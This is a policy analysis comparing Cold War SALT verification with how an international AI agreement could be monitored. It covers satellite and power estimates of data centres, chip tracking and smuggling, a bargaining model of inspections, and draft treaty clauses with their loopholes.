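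Verification also had a small success at the Memphis site. The company had permits for 15 temporary gas turbines, but aerial photographs in spring 2025 showed 35. After residents complained, the company began removing the extra turbines, and a satellite image that October showed 12. A foreign government could count turbines by satellite, but it would need permission to fly over the site and the utility's cooperation to see the electricity records.

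A site's equipment shows how much power it could use, but Epoch AI estimates that actual consumption averages 60 to 80 percent of that capacity. Thermal cameras can help show whether a site is busy. SatVu (2025), a company that sells thermal satellite images, published one of a large data centre used for bitcoin mining in Rockdale, Texas, in which warm chillers and transformers distinguish the active parts from the dormant ones. An analyst could tell from the image that the computers were working hard, but would need other evidence to know that they were not being used for AI.

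### From chips to megawatts

The calculation also works in the other direction. Given a number of chips, an analyst can estimate how much electricity a site needs and whether the building would look unusual:

IT power = number of chips × power per chip × overhead

IT power is the electricity the computers use. Nvidia's B200, a recent AI chip, draws about 1.2 kilowatts in the company's large server cabinets. Epoch AI multiplies this by 1.74 to include the rest of the server and the network, so each chip accounts for about 2.09 kilowatts of IT power. Cooling and other equipment typically add 20 to 40 percent.

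Colossus 2 has about 1,475,000 H100-equivalents. If all its chips were B200s, each worth 2.5 H100s, it would have 590,000 of them, drawing 590,000 × 1.2 × 1.74 ≈ 1,232,000 kilowatts, or 1,232 MW. Epoch AI's figure is 1,246 MW, but the close match mostly confirms the arithmetic, because Epoch AI usually calculates chip numbers from power with the same kind of formula. Adding 40 percent for cooling brings the total to about 1,725 MW, nearly a sixth of New York City's peak demand.

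A cluster of 1,000 H100-equivalents would need only 400 B200s and 1.2 MW of power, including cooling. The table uses the same assumptions for four cluster sizes. The last column follows Koopmanschap and Barten for the three smaller sizes.

| H100-equivalents | B200 chips | IT power | With cooling | What stands outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,475,000 (Colossus 2) | 590,000 | 1,232 MW | 1,725 MW | Far more cooling than any ordinary building has |
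| 10,000 | 4,000 | 8.4 MW | 11.7 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers |
| 1,000 | 400 | 0.84 MW | 1.2 MW | Air-cooled chillers like those on a hospital or hotel |
| 100 | 40 | 0.08 MW | 0.12 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units |

A cluster of 10,000 H100-equivalents fits in a building of about 2,000 square metres. Only 3 percent of American commercial buildings below 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so a row of cooling towers beside such a small building looks unusual. A cluster of 1,000 looks mostly ordinary. A cluster of 100 fits in a 12-metre container, and its cooling units resemble those on 43 percent of American commercial buildings.

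The smaller the site, the more candidates there are to check. Koopmanschap and Barten quote an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 MW worldwide, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW. An intelligence agency could examine a thousand sites one by one, but hardly 30,000, let alone the millions of ordinary businesses that use as much electricity as the smallest cluster in the table.

How much computing power a cluster can have without standing out also depends on its chips. By Epoch AI's figures, Horinger needs about 2.1 kilowatts for each H100-equivalent and Colossus 2 about 0.84. A 10 MW site could therefore hold about 4,800 H100-equivalents of Huawei's chips or 11,800 of the newer American ones. For now, a Chinese cluster that uses Chinese chips is easier to see than an American one with the same computing power. As chips improve, both countries will be able to fit more computing power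 into a site too small to stand out.

All this assumes that nobody is trying to hide the site. If someone is, Koopmanschap and Barten think that even clusters of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents might escape detection, though the largest would be hard to hide. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, treat satellite images as a supplement to stronger methods. One of these is national intelligence, including human sources and intercepted communications. It doesn't need the other side's consent, but they call its effectiveness unclear.

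### Following the chips

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) favours tracking chips over searching for secret buildings. One reason it gives is that data centres can increasingly train a model together, so several modest sites might replace a large one. Another is that few companies can make the chips. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced chips, three companies make the high-bandwidth memory those chips need, and only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes the most advanced chip-printing machines.

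SALT had no equivalent of the sales figures that AI chip suppliers report to their shareholders, because the Soviet Union built missiles in its own factories for its own use. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace much of the rest and leave about a million unaccounted for. They treat that million as a rough upper limit on the size of a hidden cluster. The limit is high, since a million chips could fill one of the world's biggest data centres.

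The uncertainty is greater for China because the United States restricts which chips it may buy, and some buyers smuggle restricted ones. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* adds up the possible sources of China's compute.

| Source of China's compute | H100-equivalents, median | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal purchases from foreign companies | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 |
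| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 |
| Chips abroad, used over the internet | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

Analysts know most about legal chip purchases, because the sellers are public companies that report their revenue. For Chinese-made chips, analysts can also use production bottlenecks to estimate output without seeing inside a factory. Epoch AI calculated that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its entire domestic supply of usable high-bandwidth memory in 2028, its output would reach only about 11 percent of Nvidia's.

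Smuggling is much harder to measure. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China through 2025 (range 290,000 to 1.6 million). Indictments and press investigations account for nearly 300,000 of these. Customs records are consistent with smuggling but do not prove it. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports, but two countries can classify the same shipment differently. A single criminal case can change an estimate considerably. ChinaTalk raised its median for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000 after news of an alleged plot by executives of the server maker Supermicro to sell $2.6 billion worth of Nvidia chips to China.

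The largest item in the table is the chips that Chinese companies rent outside China, in Malaysia and elsewhere, whereas Soviet silos were all on Soviet territory. A satellite can photograph the building that houses the chips but can't identify the customer. ChinaTalk asked the four main American cloud companies what share of their compute served Chinese firms, and none would say.

A second ChinaTalk author independently arrived at about 2.8 million too, by estimating how much compute Chinese companies would need for the models they train and serve. The match between the two estimates is encouraging, but ChinaTalk is confident of the figure only to within an order of magnitude. By contrast, in May 1972 the CIA could put the number of modern Soviet missile submarines at 41 to 43.

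A reader of the ChinaTalk article pointed to a Chinese government speech that put the country's AI compute at 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025. A petaflop is a million billion calculations a second. An H100 chip performs about two petaflops with 8-bit numbers and about one with the more precise 16-bit numbers, so the total could represent about 800,000 H100-equivalents if it was measured in 8-bit calculations, or 1.6 million if it was measured in 16-bit ones. The higher number is fairly close to the 1.8 million that ChinaTalk's medians imply for chips inside China. As with the American B-52s in 1979, the two sides would have to agree on what they were counting before a declared total meant much.

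### What stays hidden

Unlike a missile silo, which has one purpose, a large data centre might run AI models, store photographs or mine bitcoin, and it is only partly possible to tell which from the outside. At Horinger, Epoch AI judged that two of the three zones had enough cooling for AI and the third did not. But bitcoin mines also need heavy cooling, and the United States alone has at least 137 of them, with a combined capacity of about 10,000 MW.

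Even if analysts know that a site runs AI, they may not know for whom. Epoch AI estimates that Google's Omaha data centre has 237 MW of IT power, but Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* marks the site's likely user, Google DeepMind, as "speculative". A satellite also cannot show whether the chips are training a new model or serving a finished one to users. An agreement might treat the two very differently, since training produces more capable models while serving may only involve answering customers' questions.

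The closest SALT parallel to identifying what an AI chip is being used for is counting the warheads inside a missile. Counting MIRVed missiles by type worked partly because the work of replacing missiles was visible, whereas many AI chips can switch between training a model and serving customers within a day. A treaty that counted all of these as training chips would include much of the ordinary AI industry. Scher and Thiergart think measurements such as power consumption might distinguish the two uses, but that this would be difficult if a government were trying to mislead the observers. Temporary access to the code would help, but only the owner can grant it.

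Algorithms are even harder to observe. As training methods improve, a country can produce the same model with fewer chips, so a count of its chips becomes a poorer guide to what it can do. Laboratories used to publish much of this information. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* notes that OpenAI described the architecture, data and training recipe of GPT-3 in 2020, and that Google published detailed findings in 2022 on how compute and data affect a model's abilities. It urges companies to resume publishing such details.

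Missile designers eventually had to fly their missiles where foreign radars and antennas could follow them, but a laboratory can train and test an AI model indoors without broadcasting anything like telemetry. Outsiders may therefore learn what an unreleased model can do only when the laboratory tells them or someone leaks it. *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), an article in the CIA's journal, argues that AI will make human spies more important, partly because it will flood other sources with noise and disinformation. If so, monitoring AI would rely more on people with inside knowledge than monitoring SALT did.

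| In SALT | What outsiders could establish | In an AI program | What outsiders can establish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silo | Its location, type and approximate size | Large data centre | Its location, construction dates and approximate power |
| Warheads on a missile | Whether its type had flown with several | Work that the chips do | Very little, and it can change within hours |
| Test flight | The launch, the flight and some telemetry | Training run or model test | Usually nothing until someone discloses it |
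| Missile production | Rough estimates | Chip production and trade | Good figures for legal sales, poor ones for smuggling |

### Copies, civilian uses and speed

A trained model is a file of numbers, called weights. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte and fits on a portable drive. Copying it takes about 13 minutes over a connection of 10 gigabits a second. Counting copies of a model therefore reveals very little, although each copy still needs chips to run. Counting missiles was more informative because the Soviet Union had to build its thousandth missile much as it had built the first.

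Copying also makes it riskier to let anyone look inside. A foreign inspector who learned how a warhead worked would still have needed plutonium and a factory to make one, but someone who copies the weights has the model. An article in War on the Rocks argues that each additional assurance of compliance may expose strategically valuable information, and that trying to limit the exposure leaves more uncertainty.

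Civilian use is normal in AI, whereas it was a minor problem in SALT. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that governments' and universities' share of computing power had shrunk as companies built more. Most of what analysts find by satellite therefore has a lawful commercial purpose, and finding it does little to show whether anyone has broken an agreement.

AI data centers are also growing much faster than the American ICBM force, which had 1,054 launchers in both 1972 and 1979. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. If that trend continued for five years, the intended life of the Interim Agreement, the record would grow about 380-fold (2^(60/7)). The record for power has doubled every ten months, which would multiply it by 64 over the same period.

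Satellites can track construction, since even the fastest projects take many months. But an owner can replace the chips inside a finished building, or improve the software, without any change that would show in satellite images.

### Which side would be the silent one

Unlike the two sides in SALT, the United States and China each disclose some things about AI and withhold others.

Chinese developers such as DeepSeek publish the weights of many of their models, so anyone can download them and test what they can do. They disclose much less about hardware. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* relied partly on a leaked transcript to examine what DeepSeek could achieve with its reported chips. It also asks whether the delivery company Meituan could have trained a model with a trillion weights on 50,000 Chinese-made chips, as it claims. A published model does not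 settle such questions. Chinese sites are also scarce in public catalogues. Globaïa's *The Build-out* reports that only three of the 86 sites in Epoch AI's data were Chinese, and attributes the shortage to the limits of open sources.

Permits, utility announcements and company filings make American buildings much easier to study. A Chinese analyst could learn a lot from these documents, as Soviet analysts did from the Pentagon's annual report. But nobody wrote them to give foreign governments a full account. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* still has to estimate how much compute OpenAI, Anthropic and three other leading American developers use.

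American laboratories are more secretive about models. They keep the weights of their best released models private and have stronger ones they have not released. In November 2026 The Information reported that the Trump administration was also refusing to release information about its framework for testing new models.

Whether the United States or China stayed silent about its own program would therefore depend on what an agreement limited. If it limited compute, American negotiators would probably supply most of the figures, and China would be closer to the Soviet position in SALT. If it limited what models could do, the United States would have more to hide.

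China's openness about models may not last. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* considers what might happen when a Chinese developer matches Mythos, a powerful model from the American company Anthropic. The developer might release its model with little interference, the government might let ministries and trusted companies use it first, or the model might stay inside laboratories and ministries while outsiders hear only rumours.

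Governments may also lack figures for their own side, because private companies hold them. Soviet diplomats knew less about Soviet missiles than Soviet generals did, but both worked for the same state. ChinaTalk recommends that the US government require American cloud companies to identify their customers, because without such a rule the government cannot know how much of the companies' compute Chinese firms are using.

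## Treaty terms for an AI agreement with a party that discloses little

Negotiators would have to decide how much to ask a secretive country to reveal about its AI program. Each country has to see enough of the other's program to detect cheating, but what it sees may also help it attack or overtake the other. If every level of monitoring reveals either too little or too much, the two cannot agree. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, call this problem the main obstacle to arms control in general.

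### How much monitoring an agreement needs and can bear

Coe and Vaynman express this as a bargaining model. Country B could arm in secret, and country A is watching. In each period, a secret effort costs B an amount k and succeeds with probability λ. If it fails, A detects it with probability τ. B has no reason to cheat if:

δ × [λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ δ × λ × G − k

G is how much better off B would be with the new weapons than if A caught and punished it. S is what the two countries save by having an agreement instead of an arms race or a war. δ is a number just below 1 that discounts payoffs in the next period. The right-hand side is what B expects to gain by cheating. The left-hand side is the most B could lose, multiplied by the chance of losing it.

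For example, suppose everything in dispute is worth 100. In an arms race A would end up with 70 and B with 20, so S, the amount the race wastes, is 10. A newly armed B would get 70 instead of 20, so G is 50. Let k be 1, δ be 0.99, and λ, B's chance of success, be 10 percent. A then needs about a one in three chance of detecting each failed attempt. Monitoring has to be better if a secret program can succeed faster. If λ doubles to 20 percent, A needs an 87 percent chance of detection.

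If A can reach that level with its own satellites and spies, the two countries can make what Coe and Vaynman call a closed deal. Otherwise B has to open up, for example by admitting inspectors, and the agreement must meet a second condition:

1 + δ × E + R ≤ 1 / (1 − δ)

E is what A would get from an arms race or a war after using what it learned from monitoring. R is what B would get by expelling the inspectors and arming openly. The 1 is the value of the current period, since A can only exploit its knowledge in the next one. The right-hand side is the total value, which is 100 in the example. With the original figures R is about 24, so E can be at most 76. Inspections could therefore improve A's prospects from 70 to at most 76 without wrecking the agreement.

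In the model, agreement is difficult because inspectors learn useful things besides whether B is complying. If compliance were the only useful thing they learned about, B could safely let them inspect everything, and the countries could always reach an agreement, however tempting it was to cheat.

SALT I was a closed deal that needed no inspectors, because it limited launchers, which satellites could count. In the online appendix to *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman compare it with a failed 1964 American proposal to freeze both countries' missiles, bombers and missile defences. That plan required inspectors, whom the Soviet Union refused, and American officials privately worried that inspections would expose details of American warheads.

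Coe and Vaynman credit the satellites for the difference. But CORONA had been photographing the Soviet Union since 1960, so if satellites explain the change, it is because they improved. Coe and Vaynman also acknowledge in a footnote that the Soviet Union was well behind in 1964 and that a freeze would have kept it there.

The INF Treaty of 1987 illustrates the second condition. The United States at first demanded inspections anywhere at any time, then dropped the demand after its officials considered what Soviet inspectors might see in American factories. One Soviet plant made both the banned SS-20 missile and the permitted SS-25, and their first stages were identical. American engineers designed a scanner for the factory gate that measured the second stage inside a closed canister. It could show whether a departing missile was an SS-20 while revealing very little about the SS-25.

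AI makes both conditions harder to meet. Coe and Vaynman expect a limit to be hard to check when the limited item resembles something civilian. Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships but not military aircraft, because a factory could switch from airliners to bombers. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) describes the resulting dilemma for governments, which want to restrain a military technology but keep its civilian uses. AI chips are more like the aircraft than the battleships. AI also advances quickly, which probably raises λ.

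Inspectors in an AI data centre could do more damage than inspectors in a missile factory. They might copy a model's weights, training code that would help them build the next model, or customer records that revealed military work. E could therefore rise steeply. But companies own most large data centres, and Coe and Vaynman expect inspections of civilian sites to threaten a government less than inspections of its bases. In Iraq, by contrast, weapons inspectors wanted to see sites such as Saddam Hussein's palaces and his bodyguards' offices.

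Stricter limits also need more monitoring. A complete ban on nuclear weapons needs more than a limit of a hundred, because one hidden weapon changes the balance more when the other side has none. Likewise, a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people at every mental task, would need more monitoring than a cap on the number of large AI clusters.

### The SALT clauses in an AI treaty

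*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) proposes a 15-article treaty banning superintelligence, for a coalition led by the United States and China. Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and think that superintelligence built with current methods could wipe out humanity. Their treaty would ban any training run above 10^24 calculations and require inspectors' approval for any run above 10^22. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10^24 calculations, which is over the proposed limit.

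Baker and colleagues did not draft a treaty, but proposed six "layers" for checking one:

- security features inside AI chips
- devices that record the traffic between chips
- sensors that measure such things as a chip's power use
- programs for whistleblowers
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence

They designed each layer to provide evidence largely independent of the others, but only the last might work without the other side's cooperation.

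**Non-interference.** Scher and colleagues copied the ABM Treaty's promise not to interfere with national technical means, but they define the term to include "cyber" and "aerial" capabilities. This could protect hacking, a problem the SALT negotiators did not have. A satellite can photograph a data centre without touching it, whereas a hacker inside its network can steal or sabotage the model. If hacking is protected, a company that shuts out an intruder might be breaking the treaty. The draft, like the ABM Treaty, protects only methods consistent with international law, but governments disagree about what the law allows in cyberspace. A narrower clause could protect satellites and other remote sensors but not hacking. It should probably also cover commercial satellites, since private analysts rely on them.

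**Non-concealment.** The draft also copies the promise not to use deliberate concealment, but omits the exemption for existing construction practices. An AI version would have to specify what should stay visible, mainly cooling equipment and power connections. The negotiators would also have to decide whether an ordinary commercial design without visible fans, such as Amazon's, could break the rule. Scher and colleagues add a rule against splitting up chips or moving them between sites to avoid monitoring.

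**Visible units.** The draft departs furthest from SALT in what it limits. Satellites cannot count the calculations in a training run, and the draft regulates any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and would fit in an ordinary building. Scher and colleagues chose this threshold because such a cluster would need two years to reach the banned level of training. A SALT-style limit would apply to something much larger that analysts could recognise from outside.

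SALT I worked without a Soviet declaration, but Scher and colleagues would require a baseline declaration from every country. Within 120 days, each country would have to register the location, type and number of the chips in every covered cluster, with serial numbers where available, and then update the register every 90 days. Baker and colleagues also start from declarations, which they would check with technical layers of verification. A country unwilling to make a declaration could instead confirm or correct a list of its sites proposed by the other side.

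**The private commission.** Under the draft, a country accused of a violation would have to acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. SALT's Standing Consultative Commission, by contrast, usually met twice a year. Unresolved complaints would go to an Executive Council, initially made up of the United States and China, which could arrange closed technical sessions. Because the council decides by consensus, either country could block an inspection on its own territory.

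That veto resembles the SCC, where nobody could overrule the accused side. But the draft also lets any country take "Protective Actions" as a last resort against a suspected superintelligence project, including cyber attacks and military strikes on data centres. SALT officials could ask about a strange silo and then set the matter aside for two years. An accused government might answer less frankly if it thought the question could lead to an air strike.

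| SALT term | A version for a silent party | Draft by Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| No interference | Protects remote sensors, including commercial ones | ABM Treaty wording, extended to cyber means |
| No deliberate concealment | Keeps cooling and power equipment in view | ABM Treaty wording, without the exemption for current practices |
| Limits on visible units | Counts large sites by their outdoor equipment | Limits training calculations and registers small clusters |
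| Baseline | One side's list, confirmed by the other | Each country's own register |
| Private commission | Regular confidential meetings | Replies within five days, then a council that decides by consensus |

Scher and colleagues go well beyond SALT because they do not think technical means would detect every dangerous violation. Inspectors would watch the registered chips continuously. If a country suspected an unregistered site and the council agreed, inspectors could enter it within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year in any one country. The coalition would also monitor chip factories and restrict research that makes training more efficient. To check that researchers followed these restrictions, officials would interview them and track where they worked. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 such researchers.

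They would also offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families. A secret project needs engineers, electricians and suppliers, any of whom might talk. Baker and colleagues point out that whistleblower programs need little new technology and could start soon, but that how well they work depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal those people are. A government that chose a few trusted people and watched them closely would be safer from leaks than a company that hired thousands.

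### A cap on large clusters when one side declares nothing

Suppose two countries agree that each may have at most 20 AI sites with more than 100 MW of IT power. As with MIRVed missiles, the agreement counts every site above that size as a training cluster, whatever its owner says it is for. One country publishes a list of its sites and the other declares nothing.

The observing country would have to decide which of the other's sites were above the 100 MW line. About 80 percent of Epoch AI's power estimates are probably within a factor of 1.4 of the truth, so if errors in both directions are equally likely, a lawful site just under 100 MW has a 10 percent chance of an estimate above 140 MW. To keep the chance of falsely accusing such a site to no more than 10 percent, the observer should count only sites estimated at more than 140 MW. But then a site needs a true power of 196 MW (140 × 1.4)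 to have a 90 percent chance of being counted. A country that discloses little could build several sites of 120 or 130 MW with a good chance of escaping the count.

More photographs would not help much, because the main uncertainty is how much heat the cooling equipment can remove, and every picture shows the same equipment. The treaty could avoid this problem by basing its count on the equipment itself, for example by counting any site whose outdoor cooling units have more than a certain total fan area. Analysts can measure a fan more accurately than they can infer the power of the computers it cools, but the rule would need a separate provision for buildings that hide their fans.

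The observer would then have a good chance of catching an extra large site during construction, early enough to complain before any training began.

Changing the chips in an old building would be much harder to detect. If a 100 MW site replaced chips like those at Huawei's Horinger site with the newest American ones, it could increase its computing capacity from about 48,000 H100-equivalents to 119,000 without using more power. Satellite images might show lorries arriving, but not what they carried.

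The silent country could also train a model across several smaller sites, a risk that Scher and Thiergart expect to grow. Ten sites of 90 MW each would fall outside the count, yet at Horinger's efficiency they would together hold about 430,000 H100-equivalents. Analysts could see all ten buildings and still not know whether the sites were training one model or serving customers separately.

A small hidden site could matter too. Scher and colleagues calculate that 10,000 H100-equivalents can do about 10^19 useful calculations a second. Over 100 days, that is about 8.6 × 10^25 calculations, nearly 30 times the number used to train DeepSeek-V3. With the latest American chips, this cluster would need only about 8.4 MW of IT power. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find a data centre of this size, but are unsure about one with 1,000 H100-equivalents.

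| Violation or loophole | What outside monitoring would show | What would close the gap |
|---|---|---|
| A 21st site of 200 MW | Probably the site, during construction | No cooperation needed |
| A site of 120 MW | The site, but not reliably its power | Counting outdoor equipment |
| Better chips in an old building | Little or nothing | A chip count, or a power limit that falls each year |
| Ten smaller sites working as one | The buildings, but not the connection | Limits on network links, checked on site |
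| A hidden site of 8 MW | Perhaps nothing | A confirmed list of sites, and visits |
| Chips rented in another country | The building, but not the customer | Reports from the host country or the cloud company |

Some of these gaps can be closed without help from the country that discloses little. If chips became 2.5 times as efficient, the treaty could lower the limit from 100 to 40 MW to keep the permitted computing power the same. Owners of existing sites would object because they would have to shrink their sites or use up places in the quota. Host countries could report on rented chips.

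To address hidden sites, the silent country would have to at least confirm a list. The observer would list every AI site above 5 MW that it had found, and the silent country would add any that were missing and state that the list was complete. It would not have to disclose how many chips it had, who owned them or what they were used for. But from then on, any unlisted site above 5 MW would violate the agreement, even if its owner had an innocent explanation.

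A list of declared sites would make a secret network riskier to build, just as a list of silo locations would have made disguised silos riskier in 1979. If the network had ten hidden sites and the observer had an independent 20 percent chance of identifying each one, the observer would have about an 89 percent chance (1 − 0.8^10) of finding at least one. An honest government could omit a site by mistake, so it would first have to require its companies to report their sites.

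The observer would need some access to the listed sites to tell whether several of them were training one model. Scher and Thiergart favour limiting the network connections. A group of 128 chips, for example, could have fast links to one another but only slow links to anything else. The slow links would be fast enough to send text to customers but too slow for the data that chips exchange during training. Inspectors would have to check and monitor the cables but would not need to read any code. Like the scanner at the Soviet missile factory, the check would let inspectors answer one question while revealing little else.

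On these assumptions, the smallest useful package is a confirmed list of sites, occasional visits to suspected unlisted sites, and inspections of network cables. The cable inspections are the least certain part, because if engineers learn to train models over slow connections, sites could train a model together without inspectors finding anything wrong.

### Whether outside monitoring would be enough

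The case for SALT as a model for AI is that the United States reached two agreements with a government that disclosed almost nothing and admitted no inspectors. Coe and Vaynman's theory supports this case up to a point, since a closed deal requires only enough monitoring to make cheating unattractive. The naval treaties of the 1920s and 1930s also restrained the construction of large warships for over a decade without inspectors. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, and a gigawatt data centre is similarly hard to hide.

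Those treaties also show a weakness of limiting only what is visible. The great powers spent less on large warships but kept arming in other ways. Governments that agreed to cap large data centres might instead spend the money on better algorithms, or on many smaller sites.

The strongest objection to relying on satellites is that better algorithms reduce the hardware needed for training. Scher and colleagues cite 2024 research finding that the computation needed to train a model of a given ability falls to a third of its previous level each year. If that continued, a model that needs a cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents today would need about 11,000 in two years and 1,200 in four. The cluster needed today is easy to see from orbit, but the one needed in four years could pass for an ordinary building. Missile silos, by contrast, did not shrink while SALT was in force. Scher and colleagues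 want to restrict research for this reason, but a ban on research is even harder to check than a ban on training. A SALT-style treaty could instead last only two or three years, with lower limits in each new version.

The two positions partly reflect different fears. The Carter administration's standard of "adequate" verification tolerated small hidden violations. Someone who mainly wants to slow an expensive race, or to avoid a sudden jump in a rival's military power, could tolerate similar violations of an AI treaty. Scher and colleagues could not, because they think a single superintelligence built anywhere would endanger everyone. If they are right, the SALT standard is far too loose, and even their own inspections might not be enough.

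But a government that asks for more access may not get it. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their inspections could leak sensitive information and that no government was ready to accept their treaty in 2025. Baker and colleagues want technology that would let a country prove what its chips had done without revealing its code or models, which would ease the conflict between transparency and security. But they say a country could probably circumvent the chip features and monitoring devices until engineers had done much more work on them. Before then, two governments that wanted an agreement would have to rely mainly on national intelligence, whistleblowers and whatever inspections both would accept. A cap on the largest sites would be the easiest term to check by these means.

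### Diplomacy in late 2026

International AI diplomacy has so far produced more declarations than limits. On 23 November 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*).

Two weeks earlier, six countries and ten companies, including France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, had signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*, they promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

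Scher and colleagues consider the United States and China essential to an agreement. In 2024, the two countries made a narrower commitment to restrict AI's control over nuclear weapons. Scher and colleagues suggest building on it in stages, starting with joint declarations and limited information about chips. Confidential annual reports on important AI systems and on the location and capacity of data centres would come next, and binding limits later. The Paris Call would belong near the beginning of that sequence even if both countries had signed it.

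Scher and colleagues recommend that intelligence agencies begin locating other countries' chips and data centres now, so that they have a baseline when negotiations start.
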